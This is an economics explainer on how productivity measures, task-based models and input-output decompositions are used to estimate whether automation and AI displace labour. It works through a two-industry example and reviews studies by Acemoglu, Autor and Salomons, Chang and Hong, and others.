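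Wage-bill growth fell by about 1.2 percentage points between the two periods, with roughly 0.9 points coming from slower productivity growth and 0.3 from the change in task content. These contributions are not independent, because automation also contributes to productivity growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo ask why productivity growth was so weak while automation was accelerating. So-so technologies would produce this combination, but so would a slowdown in every other kind of innovation.

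These are also changes in the wage bill, which is employment multiplied by pay. A 10% loss could mean 10% fewer jobs at the same wage, the same number of jobs at 10% lower pay, or a mix of the two. The split depends on how many people are willing to work for less, which the model leaves out.

American farming in the nineteenth century is useful for checking the method because the technology is well documented. Horse-drawn reapers and harvesters replaced manual labour, and labour's share of agricultural value added fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. In industry, which was taking on new kinds of factory and clerical work, the share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% in 1890. Total demand for labour increased because activity moved from farms to industry, where labour's share of value added was higher.

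For the two-industry economy, the labour share and TFP growth in goods are as follows.

| | Start | Automation | Outsourcing | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth, goods | – | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| Labour share of value added, goods | 62.5% | 51.3% | 57.1% | 62.5% |
| Total jobs lost | – | 12 | 4.6 | 1.5 |

The labour share distinguishes automation from neutral improvement. However, it also falls under outsourcing, because goods firms hand over work done entirely by labour and keep their capital. Wages and the price of capital have not changed, so the method would attribute the whole fall to displacement by automation. A researcher with both rows could identify all three cases.

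Market power would interfere with this test. If goods firms raised their price to 1.25 without changing how they produce, value added per unit would rise from 0.8 to 1.05 and labour's share would fall to 47.6%, a bigger drop than automation causes. Acemoglu and Restrepo rule out this explanation by assuming competitive markets, and they support their reading by comparing the estimates with separate measures of automation and new tasks across industries.

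### Why prices and quantities are not enough

The example also holds wages and the price of capital constant, so any change in how goods firms combine labour and capital must come from technology. In real economies, wages usually rise relative to the price of machines. Firms then buy more machines per worker even if technology doesn't change, and a researcher has to decide how much of the change to attribute to prices.

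If task content stays fixed, the model implies:

growth of K/L = σ × growth of (W/R) + (1 − σ) × growth of (A^L/A^K)

W is the wage and R is the rental price of capital. Economists call the last term, the growth of A^L relative to A^K, the bias of technical change. Suppose that over a decade wages rise 10% relative to the price of capital and capital per worker rises 8%. An elasticity of 0.8 accounts for the whole increase with no bias. An elasticity of 0.5 accounts for 5 points, and the other 3 points require A^L to have grown 6% more than A^K. Both explanations fit the data exactly, but in the first, firms responded to more expensive labour with techniques they already had, while in the second, much of the change came from new technology.

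More years of data do not identify the elasticity. Each period adds two facts, TFP growth and the change in capital per worker, but also two unknowns, the growth of A^L and the growth of A^K, so no equation is left to determine the elasticity. *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* (Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez, 1978) established the general result. As Oberfield and Raval put it, data over time on output, inputs and marginal products (which equal input prices in competitive markets) are not enough to identify the elasticity. The Solow residual can be calculated without the elasticity, so the data can show how much technology improved but not which input it favoured.

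Restricting the bias makes the elasticity measurable. The simplest restriction is to assume no bias, and according to *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change* (2018), most of the large literature on the elasticity does this. The next simplest is to assume that the bias grows at a constant rate. Suppose that in a second decade wages rise 20% relative to the price of capital and capital per worker rises 13%, which are 10 and 5 points more than in the first decade. If the bias was the same in both decades, the extra rise in relative wages must have caused the extra rise in capital per worker. The elasticity is then 0.5 and the bias is 6% per decade. If the bias could change, an elasticity of 0.8 would also fit, with no bias in the first decade and A^K growing 15% more than A^L in the second.

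Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour depend a good deal on what a study assumes about technological change. Oberfield and Raval report estimates of about 1 from studies that assume neutral change, and of 0.5 to 0.9 from studies that allow for a bias.

Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, disputed the accepted view that economists could not estimate the elasticity of substitution and the bias of technical change together. They generated artificial data from economies whose elasticity and bias they had chosen, then tested which statistical methods recovered those values. Estimating the production function jointly with the equations for firms' hiring and investment worked better than estimating any single equation. It worked better still when they "normalised" the function by expressing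 every variable relative to a common baseline, so that changing the elasticity does not alter the meaning of the other parameters.

Their result does not contradict the 1978 proof, because they still have to specify how the bias develops over time. Even with that specification, the true elasticity was hard to recover. Assuming a constant rate is also awkward, because economists who study automation often want to know whether it has accelerated.

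Other economists estimate the elasticity from individual factories. Wages differ persistently between American cities and regions, so a researcher can compare how much capital per worker factories use in high-wage and low-wage places. This works if local wages are unrelated to local differences in technology. But it gives the elasticity for a single factory, which is lower than the elasticity for an industry, because when wages rise, customers also switch towards producers that use less labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite firm-level estimates of 0.4 to 0.7 and use 0.8 for industries.

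Their own model makes the problem harder, because a change in Γ also changes capital per worker. They have to assume values for the elasticity and the bias before they can solve for task content. They report that reasonable changes to either assumption make little difference to the results, which gives some confidence in the estimated size of the shift against labour since 1987. The results still rely on the assumption that A^L and A^K changed smoothly, so a sudden improvement in machines that factories already had would be counted partly as a change in tasks.

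The same difficulty arises when economists infer a separate efficiency for each occupation.

### The task formula applied to AI

Economists can also use the task formula to forecast TFP growth from a technology that is still spreading. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first drafted in April 2024) does this for artificial intelligence by multiplying the fraction of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on them.

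"The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" starts from an estimate that about 20% of the work in the American economy is exposed to AI. It assumes that using AI will be worth the cost within ten years for just under a quarter of that work, or about 4.6% of tasks. For the saving on those tasks, it takes an average reduction of 27% in labour costs from experiments with AI tools. Labour is a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

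The April 2024 draft put the gain in total factor productivity at 0.71%, or below 0.55% after allowing for tasks that would be harder for AI to learn, where there is no objective measure of success. Marginal Revolution's post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) pointed out that this was the total for the decade, and suggested that 0.71 points every year would have been plausible.

Both of Acemoglu's inputs come from evidence gathered by 2023. AI systems can now do a much wider range of work with less help, so both are probably too low. If AI affected 20% of tasks and saved 30% of their cost, TFP would, by the formula, rise by 6% over the decade, about nine times the original estimate.

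Another objection concerns the kinds of gain that the formula counts. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the four channels in Acemoglu's model: automation, AI that makes workers more productive at tasks they keep, better machines for tasks that machines already do, and new tasks. The 0.66% forecast covers the first two. An AI system that discovers a drug or designs a cheaper battery may not save much on any task people already did, so its main benefit would be missing from the total.

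The formula is also an approximation for small changes. It multiplies savings by today's cost shares, which is reasonable when AI affects 5% of tasks and much less so at 50%. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) uses a task model to study automation on that scale. When machines already do most of the work, people displaced by further automation have to crowd into an ever smaller set of human tasks, so the demand for labour can fall sharply. Whether wages rise or fall depends on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation, because abundant capital makes each newly automated task add more to output. Acemoglu cites Korinek and Suh for a 100% increase in GDP in ten years. GDP also grows when capital does, so the figure isn't directly comparable with a TFP forecast, but capital alone does not explain such a large difference.

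No single number has replaced the 0.66% estimate. Later papers have mostly kept the task model and changed the inputs or the question. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) uses the model in a simulation where labour's share of income falls at every step as the automation threshold rises. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) applies the model to public finances. Its version has no separate term for new tasks, and treats a rise in the threshold as the net shift from labour to capital after any new tasks have appeared.

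Even an accurate forecast of AI's effect on TFP would be a poor guide to its effect on jobs. A TFP gain of 0.66% could come from a 14.4% cost saving on 4.6% of tasks, or from a 2% saving on 33% of tasks. If the savings came from replacing people, the second case would displace about seven times as much work. If they came from tools that help people with tasks they keep, neither case would transfer any tasks to machines.

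## What have studies using productivity measures found about employment?

TFP doesn't measure how many workers a technology replaces, but economists can still test whether employment falls where TFP rises. Autor and Salomons did this for 28 industries in 19 countries between 1970 and 2007. When an industry's TFP grew 1 percentage point a year faster than another's, its employment typically grew 0.949 points a year more slowly (standard error 0.181), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

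Makers of electrical and optical equipment raised their TFP by 4.5% a year while hours worked fell by 0.3% a year. In health and social work, measured TFP fell slightly and hours grew by 2.9% a year.

The slope does not show that technology caused the difference. In textiles and clothing, TFP grew 2.1% a year and hours fell 4.0% a year, but a switch to cheaper foreign suppliers could have both raised measured TFP and cut jobs.

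### Borrowing productivity from other countries

Statisticians use employment to calculate TFP, so an error in measured employment also changes measured TFP. Labour receives 62.5% of value added in the goods industry, so if a statistical office overstates employment growth there by 2 percentage points, value-added TFP growth will be 1.25 points too low. Errors like this create a negative slope between measured TFP growth and employment growth even if technology has no effect on jobs.

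Autor and Salomons keep a country's own counting errors out of their measure by replacing each industry's TFP growth with the average for the same industry in the other countries. For French carmakers, they use the average TFP growth of carmakers in the other countries. This works only if technology spreads between countries, and the average does predict TFP growth at home. An extra 1% of growth abroad is associated with an extra 0.3% to 0.6% at home.

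They then relate each year's employment growth to TFP growth in that year and the five years before, because the effect on jobs builds up for about three years. A rise in TFP of one standard deviation (a common measure of spread), or about 2.6%, lowers an industry's employment by 2.1%. When they compare industries only within broad sectors, such as one branch of manufacturing with another, the fall is about 1.1%, equivalent to 0.4% for each 1% rise in TFP.

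The same rise in TFP increases the industry's real output by about 1.2% but lowers the money value of that output by about 0.6%, so its price must fall by about 1.8%. Buyers therefore purchase roughly 0.7% more for each 1% fall in price. A neutral improvement leaves employment unchanged when this elasticity is 1 and reduces it when the elasticity is lower, so a fall in the industry's employment is not evidence of automation.

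Labour's share of value added also falls, by about half a percent. This is the better evidence of automation, because a neutral improvement in productivity would leave the share unchanged. However, outsourcing and market power can also reduce it.

As a check, Autor and Salomons replaced TFP with patents. For the United States they used patents granted to foreign inventors, and for other countries they used patents granted to American inventors. Industries with more patents had faster TFP growth, higher real output and a falling labour share. Employment also tended to fall, but the estimates are much less precise than those based on TFP. The check covers only the industry with the patents, so it doesn't measure effects on jobs elsewhere.

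### Why jobs came back and labour's share did not

Autor and Salomons used input-output tables to identify each industry's suppliers and customers, so they could measure how productivity growth in one industry affects employment in others. When an industry's suppliers raise their TFP by one standard deviation, its employment rises by 0.97%. Cheaper inputs lower its costs, so it can cut prices and sell more. When its customers become more productive, its employment hardly changes, possibly because they need fewer inputs for each unit they make but make more units.

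They also estimated the effect of higher spending in the whole economy. When real value added in the rest of a country grows by 1%, employment in an industry grows by about 0.6%. The table shows each of these estimates multiplied by actual TFP growth, with cumulative figures for 1970 to 2007.

| Effect of TFP growth through | Employment, % a year | Employment, % in total | Labour share, % a year | Labour share, % in total |
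|---|---|---|---|---|
| The industry itself | −0.22 | −8.2 | −0.14 | −5.2 |
| More productive suppliers | +0.35 | +13.1 | −0.01 | −0.4 |
| More productive customers | +0.05 | +1.9 | −0.06 | −2.2 |
| Final demand | +0.30 | +11.1 | −0.02 | −0.6 |
| Shifts between industries | – | – | −0.05 | −1.7 |
| **All effects** | **+0.48** | **+17.8** | **−0.27** | **−10.0** |

By this estimate, TFP growth added nearly 18% to employment but reduced labour's share by 10%, or about 6 percentage points from 67%. Wholesale trade, transport, telecommunications and finance are among the industries whose productivity growth created the most jobs in the industries they supply, partly because their customers include service industries that employ many people.

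Employment recovered because any industry that expands can add jobs. Expansion alone does not change labour's share, because an industry that grows by a tenth without changing its methods pays a tenth more in wages and also earns a tenth more on its capital.

In the two-industry economy, automation cuts total employment from 120 to 108 and labour's share of income from 62.5% to 57.0%. If households then bought about 21% more services, employment would return to 120, but labour's share would rise only to 57.3%. The share would return to 62.5% only if activity moved to industries that pay out much more of their income in wages, or if the share rose within industries.

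Activity shifted between industries in the 19 countries, but this did not help labour overall. The decline of capital-intensive industries such as mining and chemicals raised labour's share of income, but the growth of real estate, which pays very little of its income in wages, lowered it by more than 3% over the period.

Faster TFP growth did not reduce labour's share in the 1970s, but it did from the 1980s. Autor and Salomons read this as a possible shift towards technology that displaces labour. However, their model does not explain why labour's share fell fastest in the 2000s, when TFP growth was slowing.

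### Is the national gain real?

John Haltiwanger and Richard Rogerson published comments with the paper, and neither accepts the national result as an estimate of what technology caused. Haltiwanger mainly doubts the measure, because measured TFP fell in 45% of the American industries between 1970 and 2007, and it is hard to believe that technology got worse in so many of them. He also objects to using TFP from other countries, because this leaves the American surge in computer-related productivity in the 1990s out of the American figure and includes it in every other country's.

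The finding that employment falls within industries holds despite some of this criticism. Haltiwanger compared business-cycle peaks in American data and still found that 1% more TFP growth went with about 0.2% less employment growth, a smaller effect than Autor and Salomons found. But a similar study by Daron Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr, which Haltiwanger cites, found that TFP growth was followed by higher employment in the same industry.

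Rogerson objects to using industry results to draw conclusions about whole countries. A country's employment depends on many things besides TFP, including trade, labour-market institutions and how many people want to work. Economists turned to industry data because they could not separate these influences in national data. But employment in each industry depends partly on total employment in the country, so the same problem returns when they add the industries up.

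This objection applies most strongly to the final-demand estimate, which comes from comparing periods of fast and slow national growth, whatever caused them. If immigration increases a country's workforce, output and employment both rise. Applying the estimate to technology assumes that extra output from better technology would create jobs at the same rate. Without final demand, the annual gain falls from 0.48% to 0.18%, and the remaining gain depends heavily on the supplier estimate.

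Rogerson and Haltiwanger also criticise that estimate because Autor and Salomons use value-added TFP. Rogerson argues that value-added TFP already reflects progress at an industry's suppliers, so it can't separate the industry's own improvement from that of its suppliers. Both would have preferred gross-output TFP for tracing effects along a supply chain.

The findings for individual industries are therefore stronger evidence than the national total. Employment grew in all 19 countries while TFP was rising, so total employment did not fall as productivity rose, but how much of the employment growth technology caused remains uncertain.

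### Demand can change the sign

The employment loss in an industry with rising productivity also depends on how much more people buy when the price falls, which can change as the industry ages. James Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2020) looks at American textiles, steel and cars over as much as two centuries. In each, employment grew for decades while productivity rose, then fell while productivity kept rising.

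Bessen's explanation is that people eventually have enough of a product. When cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes, so they bought many more when the price fell. Once they had enough, further price cuts had little effect on how much they bought.

A neutral improvement adds jobs only when the elasticity of demand is above 1, so the same kind of technology can add jobs in a young industry and remove them once most buyers have enough of the product.

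One result from Autor and Salomons fits this account. Comparing industries within broad sectors, they find that TFP growth had almost no effect on an industry's employment in the 1970s but clearly reduced it in later decades. The decades aren't entirely comparable, because the data for the 1970s allow for only two years of delayed effects instead of five, and the effects take about three years to build up.

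If Bessen is right, it is also risky to apply a slope estimated on 1970–2007 data to a new technology, because demand for software or medical advice may respond to price more like demand for cloth in 1820 than in 1990.

### Changing only the measure

The studies so far all use TFP or a similar measure. *Do Technological Improvements in the Manufacturing Sector Raise or Lower Employment?* (Chang and Hong, 2005) applies the same method to the same data with different measures of productivity, so any difference in the results must come from the measure.

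Their data cover 458 American manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1996. For each industry, they estimate a vector autoregression, a pair of equations that predict this year's growth in TFP and in hours worked from last year's. They assume that only technology can change an industry's TFP permanently. A boom might raise TFP for a year or two because people work harder, but the effect fades. They therefore treat a permanent rise in TFP as an improvement in technology and estimate how it affects hours worked in the short run.

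They then repeat the analysis with labour productivity and with a version of TFP that corrects for returns to scale and for how hard firms use their workers and machines. The figures in brackets are the numbers of industries with estimates that are statistically significant at the 10% level.

| Measure of productivity | Industries where hours rise | Industries where hours fall |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | 320 (133) | 138 (25) |
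| Labour productivity | 107 (17) | 351 (174) |
| Corrected TFP | 161 (43) | 297 (100) |

Hours rise in 70% of industries when technology is measured by total factor productivity (TFP), but fall in 77% when it is measured by labour productivity. Michael Kiley, an economist at the Federal Reserve, had found a similar pattern for labour productivity in 1998, when its permanent part moved in the opposite direction to employment in 15 of 17 broad manufacturing industries.

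The disagreement between the first two rows comes from the mix of inputs. Labour productivity growth has three parts:

growth of Q/L = growth of TFP + s_M × growth of M/L + s_K × growth of K/L

Q is output, L is labour, M is purchased materials and services, K is capital, and the s terms are cost shares. If a firm buys a part that its own workers used to make, M/L and output per worker both rise, but TFP does not, because the extra purchases count as an input and offset the saving in labour.

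In the two-industry economy, output per worker rises 25% under outsourcing. About 70% of that rise comes from more purchased services per worker and about 30% from more capital per worker.

Changes like this were common in American manufacturing. Chang and Hong report that labour productivity grew 2.7% a year, of which TFP contributed 0.9 points, more materials per hour 1.2 points and more capital per hour 0.5 points. In leather goods, labour productivity grew by nearly 2% a year while TFP grew by only 0.1%. In their earlier draft, Chang and Hong (2003), *On the Employment Effect of Technology*, a typical permanent rise in manufacturing labour productivity was 4%, of which 2.4 points came from TFP, 1.4 points from extra materials and most of the rest from a fall in hours. They also confirmed that hours fell after permanent increases in materials or capital per hour.

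Chang and Hong conclude that TFP is a more natural measure of technology than labour productivity. Their argument is convincing for outsourcing but less so for automation, because "so-so" technologies raise labour productivity but have little effect on TFP.

In the third row of the table, which corrects for effort and returns to scale, the majority switches back to falling hours. The uncorrected TFP figures may therefore still reflect booms, which raise hours and measured TFP together. Chang and Hong are cautious about the correction because its results change with the outside events used to estimate it, and most of its statistical power comes from swings in oil prices. Allowing for market power also weakens their main finding. Assuming a 10% markup over cost reduces the estimated immediate rise in manufacturing hours from 0.35% to 0.09%, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable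 from zero.

Chang and Hong also reach the opposite conclusion from Autor and Salomons, although both papers use TFP for industries. This may be partly because Chang and Hong study 458 narrow industries, while Autor and Salomons study 28 broad ones. When plastic bottles become cheaper, their producers can take sales from producers of glass bottles. In the narrow data this moves sales between industries, but in the broad data most such shifts happen within a single industry and cancel out. Narrow industries should therefore behave more like individual firms, with more responsive demand and more job growth. The samples and statistical methods also differ, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

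### The first year or two

Economists who study recessions have argued about the same question over a shorter period. In real business cycle theory, improvements in technology cause booms, so hours worked should rise when technology improves. Galí (1999), in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, found instead that hours fell after an improvement and stayed low for some time. He treated permanent changes in national labour productivity as changes in technology, much as Kiley did for industries. Most of his results also held in the majority of the G7 countries.

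One explanation is that firms are slow to change their prices. If prices don't fall straight away, customers buy the same amount as before, and firms need fewer workers to make it. Final demand is also fixed in the two-industry economy, so even the neutral improvement there eliminates 1.5 jobs. Hours can therefore fall in the short run even when the technology is neutral between machines and people.

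Galí's measure has the weakness that Chang and Hong identified, because a lasting change in capital taxes, for example, would change capital per worker and therefore labour productivity. Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, use the corrected residual instead. They estimate technology for each industry, using the hours-based adjustment for utilisation, and then aggregate the estimates.

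Ordinary TFP tends to rise with hours, but the corrected series has a correlation of −0.48 with hours in the same year. When technology improves, hours and business investment fall sharply within the year and output barely changes. Hours recover over the next two years and output rises strongly, eventually by about 1.5% for a 1% improvement in technology. The published article from this work, Kimball, Fernald and Basu (2006), reports the same pattern.

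Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson (2003), in *What Happens After A Technology Shock?*, reply that hours per person rise after an improvement in technology, along with consumption, investment and output. They attribute the opposite finding mainly to how other economists treat slow movements in hours. Researchers should analyse the level of hours per person if it tends to return to normal, and its yearly change if it drifts without limit. Analysing levels generally shows hours rising after an improvement, while analysing yearly changes generally shows them falling. In *The Response of Hours to a Technology Shock* (2003), they applied their approach to an earlier version of the corrected residual and again found that hours rose.

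Basu and colleagues attribute the rise to a coincidence. Before 1973, American technology improved quickly and hours per person were high, partly because more people worked on farms. Afterwards, technology improved more slowly and hours were lower. In a method that uses the level of hours, this single shift can look like a link between hours and technology. When Basu and colleagues allow for the shift, the statistical connection that Christiano and colleagues relied on disappears. They also point out that studies using several quite different methods find a short-run fall in hours.

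Basu and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, at least for the first year. The evidence that slow price changes are the cause is more mixed. Basu and colleagues cite an Italian study by Domenico Marchetti and Francesco Nucci, which found that technology reduced the use of inputs only at firms that rarely changed their prices. But Chang and Hong found a correlation of −0.01 between how long prices stayed fixed and how hours responded across 87 American manufacturing industries.

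This debate matters less for the question of replacement than it first appears to. Basu and colleagues find that hours return to normal or slightly above within a few years, so they are describing a delay. By contrast, the job losses Autor and Salomons find within industries build up for about three years and then persist.

### Firms and plants

At the firm level, the relationship is usually positive. Haltiwanger notes that many studies find strong employment growth at firms whose TFP is growing. This is consistent with industry-level job losses if the more productive firms take business from rivals that employ more people per unit of output, as French firms that bought robots did.

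The timing of productivity growth can also mislead. Haltiwanger and colleagues found that when many new firms enter an industry, its productivity growth falls over the next three years as they experiment, and rises only after the successful firms expand and the others close. An innovation may therefore eliminate jobs some years before or after it raises measured productivity, and a study that allows for five years of delay may miss some of these losses.

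In *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2018), Teresa Fort, Justin Pierce and Peter Schott used American census data on firms and plants from 1977 to 2012. They found support for both trade and technology as causes of the decline, but stressed that the contribution of each is difficult to estimate. Productivity measures do little to separate the two, because a firm that moves its most labour-intensive work abroad will usually report higher output per worker at home.

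Firms with rising TFP usually grow, but firms that adopt AI may not. Firms that bought GitHub Copilot because of a contract review later hired fewer technical workers. The two findings are compatible because a firm's TFP reflects everything that went well there, including more popular products, which bring in sales and staff. Copilot changes how programmers work, and a firm can need fewer new programmers without selling more software.

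## How do input-output tables describe production technique?

TFP combines all of an industry's inputs into one bundle, whereas input-output tables list them separately. A table for a single year shows what each industry bought from every other industry, what it paid to workers and to the owners of capital, and where its output went. This is the table for the two-industry economy at the start.

| | Goods industry | Service industry | Final buyers | Total output |
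|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | 0 | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Services | 24 | 0 | 96 | 120 |
| Labour | 60 | 60 | | |
| Capital | 36 | 36 | | |
| Total cost | 120 | 120 | | |

Each row shows who bought an industry's output, and each column shows the inputs the industry used to make it. Dividing the goods column by the total output of goods, 120, gives the input coefficients for goods, which are 0.2 for services, 0.5 for labour and 0.3 for capital.

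Wassily Leontief, the Harvard economist who developed the method in the 1930s, compiled the first American tables, for 1919 and 1929. *The Leontief-BLS partnership* (Kohli 2001) reprints part of the 1929 table. Carmakers bought $548 million of iron and steel that year and produced $5,454 million of output, so their steel coefficient, the amount of iron and steel bought per dollar of output, was about 0.10. They paid another 16 cents per dollar in wages and salaries.

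### From recipes to total output

An industry has to produce enough for other producers as well as for final buyers. In the example:

goods output = 0.2 × services output + 96

services output = 0.2 × goods output + 96

The solution is 120 of each. Real tables have dozens or hundreds of industries, so economists write the same equations with matrices. Let x be the list of outputs, f the list of final demands, and A the grid of coefficients, in which the entry in row i and column j is the amount of product i in one unit of product j. Then:

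x = Ax + f

(I − A)x = f

x = (I − A)^-1 f

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and (I − A)^-1 is the Leontief inverse. The inverse is easy to calculate by hand when there are two industries and neither buys from itself. If a unit of goods requires *a* units of services and a unit of services requires *b* units of goods, the two diagonal entries are 1/(1 − ab) and the other two are a/(1 − ab) and b/(1 − ab). Here ab is 0.2 × 0.2, so 1 − ab is 0.96.

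| Output needed from | For one unit of goods to final buyers | For one unit of services to final buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Goods industry | 1.042 | 0.208 |
| Service industry | 0.208 | 1.042 |

The goods industry has to make 1.042 units for each unit it sells to final buyers, because the service firms that supply it use some goods themselves. Final sales of 96 units of goods therefore require 100 units of goods output and 20 of services. Final sales of 96 units of services require 100 units of services output and 20 of goods, so both together require 120 units of each.

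This calculation assumes fixed proportions, meaning that a unit of goods takes the same inputs however many units firms make and whatever the inputs cost. According to Kohli, Leontief chose this simple form so that he could find every number in the model from available statistics. A single table gives all the coefficients. Researchers can avoid estimating the elasticity of substitution, which made it so hard to separate technology from prices, only because the model in effect sets it to zero.

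Input-output tables treat machines differently from materials. Leontief's first tables mixed the two, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics separated them when it built a table for 1939. Its economists reasoned that a bakery needs more flour to make more bread but does not necessarily need more ovens. They therefore kept flour in the coefficients and counted ovens as investment, which is part of final demand.

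### Counting jobs along the supply chain

Leontief's early tables measured labour in dollars. The 1939 table measured it in years of work, because the government wanted to know what would happen to employment when the war ended. If l is the list of workers per unit of output in each industry, then:

employment = l'(I − A)^-1 f

The mark after l means that the list is written as a row, so that each industry's workers per unit multiply its output. The first part of the formula, l'(I − A)^-1, gives an employment multiplier for each product, the number of jobs anywhere in the economy behind one unit sold to final buyers. In the example it is 0.625 for both products. A unit of goods needs 0.5 workers in the goods industry. The 0.2 units of services used to make it need another 0.1 workers, the goods used to make those services need 0.02, and so on in smaller and smaller amounts.

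Counting jobs at suppliers can change which industries seem to depend on a kind of demand, such as exports. In 1945 Jerome Cornfield of the Bureau used the 1939 table to find which American jobs depended on exports. Most of the jobs that depended on them directly were in metal fabrication, vehicles and industrial equipment, and fuel and power, while most of those that depended on them indirectly, through suppliers, were in trade, transport and services.

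Counting supplier jobs also distinguishes automation from outsourcing. Labour per unit within the goods industry falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in both cases. The employment multiplier for goods, which includes supplier jobs, falls to 0.521 under automation but only to 0.585 under outsourcing, because some of the work has moved to service firms.

### Splitting a change in employment

Structural decomposition divides a change in employment between labour per unit, the links between industries, and final demand. Write L for the Leontief inverse, and use 0 for the first year and 1 for the second. Final demand is the same in both years of the example, so only l and L change:

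change in employment = l1'L1 f − l0'L0 f

Adding and subtracting l0'L1 f gives two terms:

change in employment = (l1 − l0)'L1 f + l0'(L1 − L0) f

The first is the effect of labour per unit, with the new links, and the second is the effect of the links, with the old labour per unit. Adding and subtracting l1'L0 f instead gives a different split of the same total:

change in employment = (l1 − l0)'L0 f + l1'(L1 − L0) f

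For outsourcing, the first version gives −12.3 jobs from labour per unit and +7.7 from the links, while the second gives −12.0 and +7.4. Both add up to −4.6. There is no theoretical reason in economics to prefer either version, so researchers usually take the average of the two.

| Jobs gained or lost through | Automation | Outsourcing | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | −12.0 | −12.1 | −1.2 |
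| Leontief inverse | 0 | +7.5 | −0.3 |
| Final demand | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−12.0** | **−4.6** | **−1.5** |

If the Leontief inverse were the only measure of technology, automation would appear to have eliminated no jobs, and outsourcing, which involves no new technology and no gain in TFP, would appear to have created 7.5. Labour per unit alone would show almost the same loss in both. The two rows together distinguish all three cases.

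Automation does not change the Leontief inverse here because the accounts record machines as investment, not as intermediate inputs. Goods firms still buy 0.2 units of services per unit of output. If domestic firms built the machines, the jobs of building them would appear under final demand, where a researcher might well attribute them to higher spending instead of technology.

Like TFP, the decomposition can't show whether machines took over tasks or workers became better at them, so a researcher needs other evidence to attribute a fall in labour per unit of output to automation.

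### Many answers to one question

The choice between versions matters more when several things change at once. If goods firms automate and final demand grows by half over the same period, employment rises from 120 to 162. Measured at the old level of demand, the fall in labour per unit removes 12 jobs and the extra demand adds 54. Measured at the new level, the fall in labour per unit removes 18 jobs and the extra demand adds 60.

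A researcher can change the factors one at a time in any order, so a decomposition with n factors has n! versions, or 24 for four factors. Dietzenbacher and Los (2005), in *Técnicas de descomposición estructural*, a translation of a 1998 article, calculated all 24 for 214 Dutch industries between 1986 and 1992. They divided the growth in each industry's labour costs among labour cost per unit, the Leontief inverse, the composition of final demand and the level of final demand.

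In bars and restaurants, labour costs rose by 227 million guilders. If the calculation changes the level of demand first and its composition last, the shift in what people bought accounts for 120 million of this rise and general growth for 59 million. Reversing the order gives 83 million for the shift and 99 million for growth. The same data could therefore support the conclusion that the Dutch were mainly spending a larger share of their money on eating out, or that they were mainly spending more on everything.

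Dietzenbacher and Los found that the average of two versions, one that changes the factors in a given order and one that changes them in the reverse order, comes close to the average of all 24. In *Structural decomposition analysis and index number theory*, de Boer (2006) reports that averages also pass the time-reversal test, which requires that swapping the two years only reverse the signs, while none of the individual versions does.

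Older studies often used a single version of the decomposition. Postner and Wesa (1987), in *Sources of Canadian Employment Change*, argue that this led other Canadian researchers to exaggerate the role of technology and understate that of final demand. They averaged every version that made economic sense. Averaging gives one number to report, but the range across versions is still a fair indication of how reliable that number is, and a technology effect that varies greatly between versions is weak evidence.

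### What else moves the coefficients

An input-output coefficient describes what firms bought, which can change even when their technical knowledge does not. Avelino, Franco-Solís and Carrascal-Incera (2021), in *Revisiting the Temporal Leontief Inverse*, list new production processes as one cause of changes in coefficients, along with firms opening and closing, and changes in product mix, relative prices and trade policy.

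Changes in relative prices can change input-output coefficients. If cleaning contractors become cheaper, goods firms may hire more of them and employ fewer cleaners of their own, without any new technique. Attributing every change in the coefficients to technology assumes that prices had no effect.

An industry's coefficients are averages over many products, so they can change when the product mix changes, even if production techniques do not. If half of the goods industry's output is cars, which take 0.3 of services per unit, and half is clothing, which takes 0.1, the industry's services coefficient is 0.2. If cars grow to three-quarters of output, the coefficient rises to 0.25.

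Some input-output tables leave out imported inputs. If goods firms bought half of their services abroad, the domestic coefficient would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and employment would fall by 7.3 at the same final demand. The decomposition would attribute the whole loss to the Leontief inverse, even though a unit of goods would still require 0.2 units of services. Including imports in the coefficients describes technique accurately, but the researcher must then subtract imports from final demand, or the model will count foreign workers as domestic ones.

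Statisticians place each business in one industry according to its main product, though many businesses make other things too. For the 1947 American table, the Bureau of Labor Statistics dealt with some of these side products by inventing sales from the industry that made them to the industry whose main product they were. Kohli notes that this inflated gross output. Changing such rules between two tables also changes the coefficients. So does a carmaker turning its software department into a separate company, because the work moves to another column even if it is done in the same way.

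National statistical offices compile most input-output tables in money, so price changes can alter the coefficients. If services become 10% more expensive relative to goods, the recorded coefficient rises from 0.2 to 0.22 even if the quantities stay the same. General inflation has an even larger effect on the labour coefficients. If every price in the example doubled but quantities stayed the same, jobs per dollar of output would halve and final demand in dollars would double. The average decomposition would then show 90 jobs lost to lower labour per unit and 90 gained from demand, although neither labour per physical unit nor the quantity demanded had changed.

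Researchers therefore convert the tables to constant prices where they can. Dietzenbacher and Los used current prices for their 214 industries, which was enough for comparing versions, but warned that the effect of the inverse then includes changes in cost structure as well as in technology. Constant prices depend on a price index for each industry, and errors in those indexes distort the coefficients just as they distort TFP.

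### A recipe has to add up

Dietzenbacher and Los (2000), in *Structural Decomposition Analyses with Dependent Determinants*, show that some factors in a decomposition depend on each other, although the method assumes that a researcher can change one and hold the others constant. Each column of an input-output table, divided by output, adds up to one, so if the share of purchased inputs rises, the share of value added must fall.

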